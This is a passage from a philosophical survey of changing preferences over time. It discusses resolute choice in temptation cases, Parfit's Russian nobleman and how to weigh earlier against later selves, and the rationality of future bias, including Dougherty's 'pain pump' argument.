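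Bratman can avoid the conclusion. He argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) that a person who drank the toxin would later regret it, whereas someone who resisted temptation would not regret resisting. So Maria should stop after one episode but shouldn't drink the toxin, which is what most people would say. However, this means she can't get the million dollars. His answer also depends on asking whether she would regret the drinking by itself, since she would hardly regret the whole plan that made her rich.

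The cases also differ because Maria's preferences about the toxin never change. At every moment she ranks the money without the illness first, the money with the illness second, and neither last. We can therefore judge her ways of deliberating by a single ranking, and by that ranking the resolute way is the best she can manage. With television, the ranking changes, so Gauthier's argument is stronger for the toxin, where few people accept its conclusion, than for television, where most do.

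### Whether an earlier preference can bind a later self

Maria's resolution at $t_1$ expressed what she wanted then, but when she has to act on it, she wants something else. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why her perspective when she acts shouldn't determine what is rational for her at that time. He answers that part of intending something is expecting that one's later self will get swept along by the story she understands herself to be in.

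Thoma uses the change in Maria's ranking against Gauthier, who recommends the way of deliberating that best serves a person's preferences. Maria's preferences at different times favour different ways of deliberating. The best one by her ranking at $t_1$ leads her to watch one episode, while the best one by her ranking at $t_2$ leads her to watch two. So when she has to decide whether to stop, Gauthier's argument gives her no reason to.

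In 1997 Gauthier proposed another argument. Even while Maria craves a second episode today, she may prefer to watch only one tomorrow and the day after. He called these vanishing-point preferences and thought she should follow them at all times, including now. She would do better by resisting every day than by giving in every day. But as Thoma points out, she would prefer even more to resist every day except today. Unless she already wants to treat similar cases alike, her preferences give her no reason not to make one exception.

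McClennen's argument treats the stages of Maria's life as partners who all gain from cooperating. If the stages are like separate people, the Maria of $t_2$ never agreed to anything. Thoma compares her to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break, and comes back to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest without asking. It might be kind of him to help in return, but he isn't irrational if he doesn't. If the stages are one person, that person has changed her mind. Suppose Adam had promised to help Ben with his harvest, but Ben now disliked him and wanted to harvest alone. It would be bizarre for Adam to insist on helping. Thoma thinks McClennen needs the stages to be close enough for the later one to regard the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preference simply replaces the old one, and she doubts that both conditions can hold.

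A bare rule that people should do what they previously intended won't help either. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, objects that such a rule would make it rational for someone to carry out a plan even if she no longer saw any good reason for it. But if we add that she must still see good reasons, those reasons are enough, and the earlier intention makes no difference. Ferrero defends a more modest rule for people who can't think everything through again. If someone remembers an intention correctly and takes it to be as well supported as it was, she should keep it, because it summarizes her earlier thinking. If Maria were tired or distracted at $t_2$, this rule would give her a good reason not to reopen the question. The rule is less useful once she has reopened the question and finds that she still wants to watch.

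### Acting against a preference or acquiring a new one

If Maria stops after one episode but still prefers to watch another, it is puzzling what moved her to stop. *Guard against temptation* raises this problem for theories on which it is rational not to reconsider an intention, and solves it by distinguishing the judgments of a person at a moment from those of the person over time. When tempted, Maria can identify with the person over time and act on that person's judgment.

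But perhaps Maria stops because her resolution has changed her preferences, so that at $t_2$ she prefers one episode to two. In that case a sophisticated chooser would also watch one episode, since she would predict at $t_1$ that she would stop. Resolute choice would then be sophisticated choice by someone who cares about keeping her resolutions, rather than a separate way of choosing. Economists who define preference as a disposition to choose have to describe every resolute person this way, because on their definition nobody deliberately chooses against her preferences.

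In later work, Bratman moved towards this second description. He suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan that her current preferences oppose, it may put pressure on her to change those preferences. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party, knowing that once there she will think it better to have more. Bratman proposes that her aim of governing her own life over time could bring her evaluation back into line with the resolution. He thinks this aim is more plausibly worth having than the simple liking for steadfastness that Jordan Howard Sobel had proposed, which he thinks amounts to wanting a tidy mind.

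Suppose that at $t_2$ the second episode is worth 10 to Maria and stopping is worth 7. If her aim of governing her own life over time adds 4 to the value of keeping her resolution, stopping is worth 11 and she now prefers it. If it adds only 2, stopping is worth 9 and she still prefers to watch. Bratman accepts that the aim will sometimes be too weak. It supports keeping a resolution only if everything the person cares about, including the aim itself, favours keeping it on balance.

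This removes the puzzle about motivation, because Maria acts on a preference she has when she stops. It also makes the argument depend on an aim she may not have. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that people who can plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to have this aim. A follower of Hume will probably see this as a claim about what people ought to care about rather than a requirement of coherence.

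Bratman also says that Odysseus manages himself but does not govern himself. The ropes get him past the rocks by preventing him from acting on what he wants while the Sirens sing. A person who has come to prefer keeping her resolution can keep it without being restrained.

### Thoma's conclusion

Thoma traces the problem to the assumption, which decision theorists often make without stating, that a person acts rationally if she does well by the preferences she has when she chooses. Thoma concludes that, on this assumption, Maria is irrational to resist the second episode unless somebody finds a better argument than Gauthier's or McClennen's.

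She thinks we have good reason to drop the assumption. People usually prefer one outcome to another because of more basic desires, and a preference can represent those desires badly. Maria wants to be entertained and to finish her work. If finishing her work matters more to her throughout, then her preference at $t_2$ for a second episode is a mistake about what she wants, and it is rational for her to stop. Justifying this doesn't require a theory of resolutions. If her basic desires really do change at $t_2$, all the earlier objections apply again. So the arguments for resoluteness are nearly always either unsuccessful or unnecessary.

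Thoma allows one exception, if Maria's desires leave open whether one episode or two would be better, so that both rankings are acceptable throughout. A policy of keeping to one ranking would then be useful, because it would keep her from watching nothing, which is worse than one episode on either ranking.

We can't settle which of Maria's preferences to trust by how long each one lasts, even though one lasts only half an hour and she holds the other before and after it. Thoma mentions Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves, with good information, to give birth without an epidural, and then asks for one during labour. Her brief preference may well be the better guide to what she cares about. So rationality can't require everyone to resist whatever they had previously resolved to resist.

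Thoma (2017) argues more generally, in *Advice for the Steady*, that the usual requirements of decision theory, including the requirement to choose what one most prefers, hold only for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. People who don't want this stability have more freedom in what they can rationally choose.

### Stopping in time without a plan

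Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think a person may not need a resolution at all. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from their 2012 paper, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never stop her from finishing the memo, but if she goes on long enough she won't have time. Similarly, someone writing a book could do something more enjoyable on any given morning without endangering the book, but if she did so every morning she would never write it.

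These people's preferences needn't change. Their difficulty is that their goal is vague and takes many small steps, none of which is necessary. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that having such a goal permits a person to do something other than what would be best at that moment. To be rational, she has to do this often enough to reach the goal. She has to stop browsing in good time, but she doesn't have to fix the time beforehand, and if she does, it doesn't much matter whether she keeps to it exactly.

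This account is sensible for a whole evening of television, if we think of the evening as a long series of minutes. Maria does not need a resolution to stop at nine, provided that she stops early enough to finish her work. The account is less helpful with Thoma's original example, in which watching the second episode alone keeps Maria from finishing. There she has only one chance to stop, at $t_2$, when she would rather go on watching.

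## Parfit's Russian nobleman

Maria returned to her original ranking by the end of her coffee break. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose change of preference lasts. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and is revocable only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

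Suppose he is 25 when he signs and 50 when he asks. Let "give" mean that the peasants get the land and "keep" that he does:

$$\text{give}\succ_{25}\text{keep},\qquad \text{keep}\succ_{50}\text{give}.$$

Maria's two rankings of the evening cup had this form. But the Russian at 50 has a settled view of how to live and thinks his younger self was naive. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, suggests that people readily side with the earlier preference in cases of temptation because the later one is brief and depends on a particular situation, such as sitting at a poker table. They do so less readily when the change is lasting and comes from something profound, such as becoming a parent.

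Parfit draws a similar line for promises. If you promise never to give a friend cigarettes, you may refuse him when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. Odysseus's crew may likewise refuse to untie him. But most of us believe that someone who is thinking clearly can release us from any promise we made to him. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, but then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

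Because the Russian is thinking clearly at 50, his wife can believe that he is unable to release her from her promise only if she thinks she made it, in some sense, to somebody else. She can think this if, as Parfit holds, a person's identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. Psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, can be strong or weak, and where they are weak we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife can then feel bound to the young man she married as she might feel bound to someone who has died.

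Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this reasoning also counts against the young man. If the two selves are distinct enough that the older one can't release the wife, the younger one had no right to sign away the older one's inheritance. The wife may have become a new self too, in which case she never promised anything. And if her husband's change is like a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires his wife's consent. The objection about the inheritance seems the most serious, because the young Russian is giving away land he doesn't own yet. Someone who sells a house at 30 also leaves himself without it at 50, but the house is already his to sell.

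Whatever the wife owes to whom, the young man has to decide how much his later wishes should matter to him when he signs.

### Reasons that he will have later

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that reasons are timeless. *Nagel's Internalism* discusses his example of a person who is going to Italy next summer. She will have a reason to speak Italian when she gets there, so she has a reason to learn it now, even if she has no present desire to speak it. On his view, if she ignored that reason because it lies in the future, she would be forgetting that the present is only one time among others.

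On this argument, if the Russian will have a reason at 50 to want the estates, he has a reason at 25 not to give them away. But being the same person at both ages may not be enough to connect these reasons. *Nagel's Internalism* objects that people can change their minds about centrally important matters and still be the same people, so a man's later interests needn't be his interests now.

Nagel saw the difficulty. In a passage that Parfit quotes, he imagines someone who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but who expects to value security, status, wealth and tranquillity in twenty years. If this person treats both sets of values as preferences, under the principle that he should live in whatever style he chooses, he has a reason to keep a respectable life possible. Or he could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight.

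The Russian responds in the second way. He thinks that the peasants should have the land, and that this will still be true when he no longer believes it. His reason is timeless, as Nagel requires, so Nagel's principle doesn't settle whether he should sign. The principle implies that if his wishes at 50 will give him reasons, those reasons already apply, but it doesn't settle whether those wishes will give him reasons.

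### Desires and ideals

Parfit discusses the matter in terms of what he calls the Self-interest Theory, which he rejects. On this theory, each person has most reason to do what will be best for himself over his whole life. If fulfilling his desires is what is best for him, the young man must give his future desires the same weight as his present ones, discounting them only for the chance that he will never have them.

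If it can't matter when someone has a desire, as a defender of the theory may say, then past desires should count too. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he wants above all to save Venice, and pays regularly into a fund for it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. He has only a few years left, so if both the strength and the duration of a desire count, his old desire outweighs everything he will want from now on. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, though he doesn't want to pay and never will again.

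We can easily dismiss some past desires. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if he still feels like it then. But some desires don't depend on whether they last. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without thinking any less of poetry. Hardly anyone would say that he therefore had a strong reason to write poems in middle age. But if he could ignore a desire because it was past, the defender can no longer say that timing never matters, and needs another reason why a person may not ignore a desire because it is in the future.

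The Russian's desire rests on an ideal, a judgement about what is worth wanting, and Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory is indefensible when applied to such desires. It would have the young man give the same weight to what he believes is justified and to what he believes is contemptible. On this theory, he shouldn't even sign a petition if it might embarrass his conservative older self too much. Parfit compares ideals with beliefs. I can say that something is true even if I didn't believe it before and may stop believing it later, but I can't honestly say that it is true and that I don't believe it now.

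One objection is that the young man may be wiser at 50. Parfit answers that if he can already predict a particular change of mind, and thinks his later view will be better justified, he has in effect changed his mind already. If he expects the change to be a corruption, Parfit says, he should keep his current beliefs. This seems right about a change he can predict in detail, but it doesn't cover someone who expects to learn something without knowing what. If the Russian thought that twenty-five years among peasants might teach him a better way to help them, his own ideals would give him a reason to leave the document open to revision. But he seems to expect only that comfort will make him care less.

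A sceptic might still ask why the young nobleman should trust his judgement at 25 over his judgement at 50. Parfit is torn on this question, but he points out that the sceptic's argument would support more than the Self-interest Theory claims. If the young man should doubt his ideals because he may be wrong, he should give weight to the ideals of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, not just those of his older self.

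Parfit's alternative is the Present-aim Theory, on which a person has most reason to do what best fulfils his present desires, or at least those that are not irrational. Parfit argues that if a reason can apply to one person and not to another, it can also apply to a person at one time and not at another. The young man may therefore sign, and the older man may, on the same grounds, try to get the land back. The theory allows the young man to care a great deal about his older self, as he might about a friend whose politics he dislikes, but it doesn't require him to treat his older self's aims as equal to his own.

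### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew would give some weight to the older self's preferences. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, and proposes that the self making a decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of all the selves, past, present and future.

Suppose that at 25 the Russian values giving at 10 and keeping at 0, and that at 50 he values giving at 0 and keeping at 6. If the young self has a weight of $w$ and the older self has the rest, then

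$$U(\text{give})=10w,\qquad U(\text{keep})=6(1-w).$$

Giving scores higher when $10w>6-6w$, or $w>3/8$. With equal weights, giving scores 5 and keeping scores 3. A compromise can also score highest. If the young self values giving away half the land at 7 and the older self values it at 5, that plan scores 6 with equal weights, more than giving away all of it or none. A young man who counted only his present values would give everything away, because he values that at 10 and giving away half at only 7.

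Pettigrew asks whether the deciding self should get extra weight, whether every self must get some, and whether some selves deserve more than others, but leaves these questions open. One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If the Russian will be a socialist for ten years and a landowner for thirty, $w$ is $1/4$ and he should keep the land, by 4.5 to 2.5. But under this rule, as in Parfit's case of Venice, an old passion can outweigh everything a person now wants simply because it lasted so long.

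Parfit's view of identity suggests that the weights could instead depend on how closely each self is connected to the one deciding. Suppose the deciding self counts for 1 and the other for 0.4. At 25, $w$ is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71, so the Russian signs. At 50, $w$ is $0.4/1.4$, or about 0.29, so he asks his wife to revoke the document. The two selves still disagree, even though each gives the other some weight.

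If $w$ were the same at both ages, the average would be too, so the Russian's overall preferences would be time-consistent even though his values had changed completely. But with equal weights, at 50 he would have to let the peasants have the land, partly for the sake of ideals he had come to reject. Parfit thinks that someone who has lost a desire by changing his mind about what is worthwhile can rationally ignore it, unless he regards the change as a corruption. So anyone who wants this kind of consistency has to deny Parfit's plausible claim about past ideals.

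The numbers are also a problem, because a person's choices, even among gambles, show the proportions between his utilities but not the size of the unit. The older man's choices would be the same if we wrote 12 for keeping instead of 6. But giving would then win only when $w$ was more than $6/11$, so equal weights would favour keeping. We therefore need a common unit for the two selves before "equal weights" means anything.

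Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, is fairly untroubled by such comparisons. People say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, and this seems meaningful even if philosophers disagree about what makes it true. He also suggests that we can measure how much someone favours a thing by how strongly he prefers it to something he is indifferent towards. This identifies what to compare but gives no method for comparing it. We could ask how many years of good health the Russian would give up at each age to have his way about the land, but this works only if a year of health matters equally to him at 25 and 50, which is itself a comparison between the two selves. Rough judgements may still be possible. A passionate socialist probably cares more about giving the land away than a mildly greedy landowner cares about keeping it, but it is hard to believe that anybody could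 tell a $w$ of 0.37 from one of 0.38.

### When the choice determines the values

In Parfit's story, the young man expects his ideals to fade whatever he does. We can change the story so that owning land is what would make them fade. He will then be glad of whichever choice he makes, as a socialist if he gives the estates away and as a landowner if he keeps them. Bykvist has a similar example about a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses.

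Telling the Russian to follow the preferences he will actually have won't help him, because whether he gives the land away or keeps it, his choice will have been right. He would have to know what he was going to do before he could find out what he should do, and by then he would have nothing left to deliberate about.

Bykvist describes a worse case, a pattern of attitudes that we can read as a woman's attitudes to marriage. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is neutral.

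| | Her attitude to single life | Her attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

Two principles seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while leading it. Married life would then be good for her and single life would not, so single life can't be better. The second is that if she would prefer one life whichever of the two she led, that life is better for her. She would prefer single life either way, so single life is better.

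Bykvist gives up the second. He has another argument against it, about a person with three possible lives. As a philosopher, this person would rank farming first, philosophy second and fiddling third. As a fiddler, he would rank philosophy first, fiddling second and farming third. As a farmer, he would rank fiddling first, farming second and philosophy third. His preferences would be transitive in each life. But for any two of these lives, he would prefer the same one whichever of the two he led. The principle therefore makes philosophy better for him than fiddling, fiddling better than farming, and farming better than philosophy.

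Bykvist's own solution lets each possible self judge only the life it leads. We compare how much the woman would favour marriage if she were married with how much she would favour being single if she were single. The scores are 6 and 0, so marriage is better for her. For the Russian whose values depend on his choice, the scores are 10 for giving and 6 for keeping.

This solution avoids the contradictions, but it oddly favors marriage for the woman, who will wish she were single whatever she does. Marriage comes out ahead because it would raise her opinion of both lives by 8, much as a drug might if it made her pleased with everything. Bykvist could fairly reply that she would in fact be enjoying her life. In any case, he is asking which life is better for the person who leads it, and the Russian isn't giving away his estates for his own benefit. Bykvist notes that ideals typically don't depend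 on their own persistence. He wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares. Similarly, a young socialist who learned that he would be a very contented landlord might see that as a further reason to sign away his estates.

### What decision theory can represent

All of this assumes that the Russian's fundamental preferences have changed and that he hasn't merely learned something. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) argue in *Preference Change* that people must have some fundamental preferences. Otherwise each preference would rest on another, in a chain that was either infinite, and so too long for a brain to store, or circular. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money can't then say that she prefers thought to money because she prefers philosophy to finance.

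The Russian's fundamental preferences might not have changed. Perhaps he always wanted to relieve poverty and has since read that dividing up estates makes it worse. Or perhaps he always wanted people to admire him, and he now spends his time with different people. Stigler and Becker explained fashion in roughly this way, as a constant desire for distinction that different clothes satisfy in different years. Pettigrew doubts that such explanations cover every case. A person who loved rollercoasters at twenty and prefers steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along, but it isn't clear what a new parent wanted all along. If we say that the Russian has always wanted to live by his own values, we make him sound more self-absorbed than he was, because at 25 he wanted the peasants to have land.

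Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory can describe a fundamental change simply. It separates a person's acts, the possible states of the world, and the consequences of each act in each state. New information changes the probabilities of the states, while a fundamental change alters the utilities of the consequences.

Savage's theory can also describe a change that a person foresees. Suppose the young man thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he will lose his ideals, and that without the document he would then keep the land. By his present utilities, doing nothing is worth $0.2\times10=2$. If he signs, the plan fails only if he loses his ideals and his wife gives in. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she would give in, signing is worth $0.92\times10=9.2$, so he should sign. This calculation leaves out the utility of 6 that he will later assign to keeping the land. His future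 values affect it only through the probabilities of what he will do. Anyone who uses the theory in this way has therefore already decided that only present values count.

Jeffrey's model is more flexible because it allows preferences about any proposition, including "I am still a socialist at 50", so the young man can have preferences about his own future preferences. However, these don't give him a neutral way to decide between his present and future preferences. As Pettigrew points out, a person's preferences about what to prefer often change along with their other preferences, and at 50 the Russian is probably glad that he is no longer a socialist.

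Some writers have tried to model how the change happens. In Franz Dietrich and Christian List's model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate him, while his ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed. Suppose giving the land away is just, keeping it is comfortable, and the Russian ranks justice above comfort. While both motivate him, he prefers to give the land away. If justice stops motivating him, he is moved only by comfort and prefers to keep it. Strohmaier and Messerli note that this model doesn't cover people who form a preference where they had none. They also discuss Richard Bradley's idea that a person's attitudes form a network, in which a change in one desire can spread to the others, as a change in belief does.

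These models explain how a man could move from one set of values to the other, but not whether he should. They do draw attention to whether his resulting preferences are coherent. If only some of the Russian's preferences about the land change, his preferences may become cyclic, and he then has to revise others to make them coherent.

### Whether the change itself is a fault

Suppose he does revise them, so that his preferences are coherent at 50, as they were at 25. A critic who still calls the change irrational must hold that rationality requires people to keep their fundamental values. By that standard, it is also irrational for the tax accountant in Strohmaier and Messerli's example to have given up his childhood wish to be a firefighter, or for a greedy young heir to become a socialist at 50. Pettigrew objects to resolute choice on related grounds, arguing that a person who had to follow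 the life plan he liked best at the start could never rationally form a new preference and act on it.

The young man's word "corrupted" seems to express a different criticism, that socialism is right and that he will be wrong to abandon it. Somebody who shares his politics may well agree. But that person should think just as badly of a landowner who never had any ideals to lose. What is wrong with the older man, if anything is, is what he values at 50, and the fact that he once valued something else doesn't make it worse. (He may also have deceived himself on the way, by believing whatever made it comfortable to keep the land. That would be a fault in how he handled the evidence.)

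He could be irrational at 25, though, if he prepared badly. If he had signed a document that he could revoke by himself, and foresaw that he would revoke it, he would have made the naive Maria's mistake and paid a lawyer for nothing. This criticism relies on the preferences he has when he signs, so both Parfit and Pettigrew can accept it. They disagree about a young man who binds himself to give away so much land that his older self is left destitute. On the Present-aim Theory, he is irrational only if he now cares how his older self will live. Pettigrew would say that he left his older self out of the calculation, but can't say how much land he should have kept until something fixes $w$.

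## A painful operation yesterday or tomorrow

The Russian's ranking reversed because his values changed, but a ranking can also reverse overnight without such a change. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines surgery that is perfectly safe but extremely painful. The patient gets no anaesthetic because she has to cooperate with the surgeon, and afterwards a drug removes her memory of the last few hours.

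Suppose Maria wakes up in a hospital on Wednesday morning and can't remember whether she has had her operation. The nurse knows that one patient suffered for ten hours yesterday and another will suffer for one hour later today, but not which of them is Maria. While the nurse goes to check, Maria hopes that she is the one who suffered yesterday. Parfit thinks that most of us would hope the same, and that the amnesia doesn't explain this preference. In his second version, the patient remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either she had five hours of pain and it is over, or she had two hours and has one more to come. Parfit would again prefer the five hours, even though the total is larger.

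If someone had asked Maria on Monday, she would have preferred the short operation:

$$(\text{1 hour},\ \text{Wed})\succ_{\text{Mon}}(\text{10 hours},\ \text{Tue}),\qquad (\text{10 hours},\ \text{Tue})\succ_{\text{Wed}}(\text{1 hour},\ \text{Wed}).$$

She dislikes pain as much on Wednesday as she did on Monday, and she has learned nothing new about either operation. On both days she wants as little pain as possible ahead of her. On Monday that meant one hour instead of ten, and on Wednesday it means none instead of one. Philosophers call this attitude future bias. She prefers pains to be past and pleasures to be future, even if that means more pain or less pleasure in total.

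### Preferences about what nobody can change

When Maria changed her mind about the $100, she could act on it, and a dealer could make money from her. But no dealer can offer her ten hours of pain yesterday in exchange for one hour today, so her reversal about the pain seems harmless. One might add that it makes sense to care less about what we can't affect.

Parfit rejects this defence. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon, and that he can't prevent it, doesn't feel as he would if it were already over. And a preference doesn't become rational because nobody can act on it, since it might be absurd and just happen to do no harm. One could also defend future bias as useful, because it stops us from being distracted by pains we can no longer avoid, but caring more about the near future is useful in a similar way, since we have less time to avoid a pain that is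 close.

The opposing view, temporal neutrality, is that past, present and future pains count equally. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, finds this view in Adam Smith, whose impartial spectator sees a person's present and future from nearly the same distance. A temporally neutral person may still want her life to go from rags to riches, because that preference doesn't depend on how much of her life is already over.

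Parfit imagines a man called Timeless who is neutral in this way. When Timeless learns that his ten-hour operation was yesterday, and not later today as he had feared, he is just as glum as before. Most of us think he is making a mistake, but it is hard to say what it is. If we tell him that the pain is over and done with, we only repeat that it is past. He also has an advantage over us, because on his deathbed he could enjoy looking back on his whole life as much as he once enjoyed looking forward to it.

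Our own attitudes to past pain aren't uniform either. Parfit is completely indifferent to the worst pain he can remember, which lasted for three days in 1979. But he imagines being in exile and hearing that his mother faces months of agony before she dies, and then, a day later, that it is over and she is already dead. He would be hardly any less distressed, though the second report should be a great relief if pain stopped mattering once it was past.

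### Dougherty's two pills

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a case in which future bias does affect what someone does. Maria now faces one of two equally likely courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, while the late course involves three hours on Thursday. She will again forget any operation soon afterwards, but she always knows what day it is.

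Dougherty assumes that she is averse to risk, meaning that whenever she faces an even gamble, she will accept some small increase in her average pain to bring the better and worse outcomes closer together. The case then has three steps.

1. **Monday.** She faces five hours of pain or three. The hospital offers a pill, Help Early, that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes in the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes in the late one. The outcomes become 4 hours 31 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. The gap between them halves, and her average pain rises by only one minute, so she takes the pill.
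2. **Wednesday.** If she is on the early course, four hours are already behind her and she has 31 minutes to come. If she is on the late course, she has 3 hours 31 minutes to come. The hospital offers a second pill, Help Late, that adds 30 minutes in the early course and removes 30 in the late one. This shrinks the gap from three hours to two and leaves the average as it was, so she takes this pill too.
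3. **Thursday.** In the early course the pills have changed her pain by $-29+30=1$ minute, and in the late course by $31-30=1$ minute. She has an extra minute of pain for certain and has gained nothing.

Dougherty calls her a "pain pump". Knowing about both offers in advance doesn't prevent this. To see why, suppose she scores each course by the square of the hours of pain still ahead of her and averages the two scores, where lower is better.

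| Pills taken | Total pain, early course | Total pain, late course | Score on Monday | Score on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 h | 3 h | 17.00 | 5.00 |
| Help Early only | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 16.38 | 6.32 |
| Help Late only | 5 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 18.25 | 4.25 |
| Both | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 17.13 | 5.07 |

On Monday, Help Early improves her score, and on Wednesday, Help Late does, in each case whether or not she takes the other pill. Yet on both days she prefers taking neither pill to taking both. Her preferences on the two days are like those of the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

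### Whether the pills count against future bias

Maria could avoid her loss if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse the second pill, so one might blame the loss on her inability to bind herself and not on her preferences. Dougherty points out that this defence would also excuse people with cyclic preferences, who could avoid money pumps in the same way.

Another defence is to treat Maria on Monday and Maria on Wednesday as two people who happen to disagree, since someone can be liberal in her youth and conservative in middle age without being irrational. Dougherty replies that the conservative has rejected her earlier views, whereas Maria still thinks on Wednesday that her Monday ranking was the right one to have on Monday. She therefore endorses both of the preferences that together leave her with an extra minute of pain.

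This seems to be the strongest part of his case, but it depends on what "endorse" means. Podgorski argues that it can't mean wanting to have the preference. On Monday, Maria would much rather not be future-biased on Wednesday, since the table shows that taking Help Late raises Monday's score in either case. It also can't just mean believing that the preference is rational, because she might have good evidence for that belief, such as the testimony of thoughtful experts, even if it were false.

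The argument also needs Maria to be averse to risk, and one could reject that aversion as irrational instead. Dougherty is reluctant to do so, because it would then be irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to make a profit. In 2015, Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan objected specifically to risk aversion about pain. They argued that two hours of pain are twice as bad as one, but a person who chooses as Maria does must treat them as more than twice as bad. Podgorski answers that the squares in a table like this one needn't measure how bad she thinks the pain is and may only describe how she chooses when she is uncertain.

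A third possibility is that future bias and aversion to risk are each permissible but irrational together, as three preferences can be when they form a cycle. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023) accepts that the combination is irrational but denies that either attitude must therefore be irrational by itself. It adds that if one of them is, we have no reason to think it is future bias. Dougherty grants that the third possibility would conflict with few intuitions, but he can't see what would be special about this pair of attitudes. He concludes that future bias is irrational, but hesitantly, because a rational person would then have to be indifferent between a root canal that starts in a minute and one that is already over.

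Podgorski adapts an example that Christian Tarsney published in 2017 to describe a case in which future bias leaves someone worse off even without aversion to risk. A demon has given Tim thousands of electric shocks, and Tim has lost count. The demon now offers him one more. If Tim accepts, the demon will use a time machine to send back instructions to give him 10,000 shocks before this decision. If he refuses, the instructions will be for 10,005. A future-biased Tim refuses. Podgorski adds an earlier offer, on the first day, to make three of the shocks painless in return for two extra shocks after Tim's final decision. Tim accepts this because all five shocks are still ahead of him. He ends up with 10,002 painful shocks before the final decision and two after it, when he could have had 10,000 before it and one after. People who think time travel is impossible may not find the case convincing.

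### A longer massage now or a shorter one later

Greene and Sullivan's own argument against future bias is about regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Massimo, who loves massages and can have a longer one early or a shorter one later. Suppose he is choosing between an hour on Monday and half an hour on Friday, and doesn't care at all about past pleasures.

If Massimo takes the hour-long massage, then on Tuesday he has nothing to look forward to and wishes he had chosen the half-hour on Friday. If he chooses Friday, he is glad of it from Tuesday until the massage, and afterwards neither massage matters to him. Greene and Sullivan hold that a fully informed person may choose an option she knows she will never regret over one she knows she will regret, so Massimo may choose the half-hour. If he does so every week for a year, he gets 26 hours of massage instead of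 52. Greene and Sullivan find this absurd, and since the principle about regret does not seem to be at fault, they blame future bias.

Podgorski replies that Massimo can't avoid regret by choosing the half-hour massage. On Monday both massages are still in the future, so he will regret giving up the better one as soon as he has booked the other. The argument works only if the two massages are equally long. In that case he can avoid regret by waiting until Friday, but he also loses nothing by waiting, so it is hard to see why waiting would be absurd.

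The principle is also questionable. Podgorski takes an example from Pettigrew about two pills. The first makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second makes her hate both, but chocolate slightly less. She can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate. Only the second option leaves her with no regrets, because she will prefer chocolate whichever pill she takes, but it would be strange to choose a dessert she will hate over one she will love. Podgorski suggests limiting the principle to regrets that a person already endorses when she chooses. Massimo might endorse his regret, since he has the same attitude to the past on Monday as on Tuesday, but this again requires an account of endorsement.

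Real people may not be as indifferent to the past as Massimo. If a past minute of pleasure still counts for three-quarters of a future one, his hour is worth 45 minutes on Tuesday. That is more than the half-hour he gave up, so he doesn't regret his choice. He regrets it only if past pleasures count for less than half as much as future ones. Similarly, Maria hopes for the ten-hour operation only if an hour of past pain counts for less than a tenth as much as an hour of future pain.

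Psychologists were late to test how much weight people give the past. The first study Callender knows of is by Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson, from 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Greene and colleagues from 2022 for the claim that people seem to give future satisfaction more weight than past satisfaction. According to *Exploring arbitrariness objections to time biases*, research shows that people tend to prefer a painful operation to be in the past rather than the future, and probably still do if the past one was much more painful. Callender, however, notes that Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that the preference in Parfit's case was weaker than philosophers often suppose. Results about pain also don't show how Massimo would feel about a massage. Podgorski observes that these experiments test what people prefer, not whether they think their preferences are rational.

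### Looking for a difference between past and future

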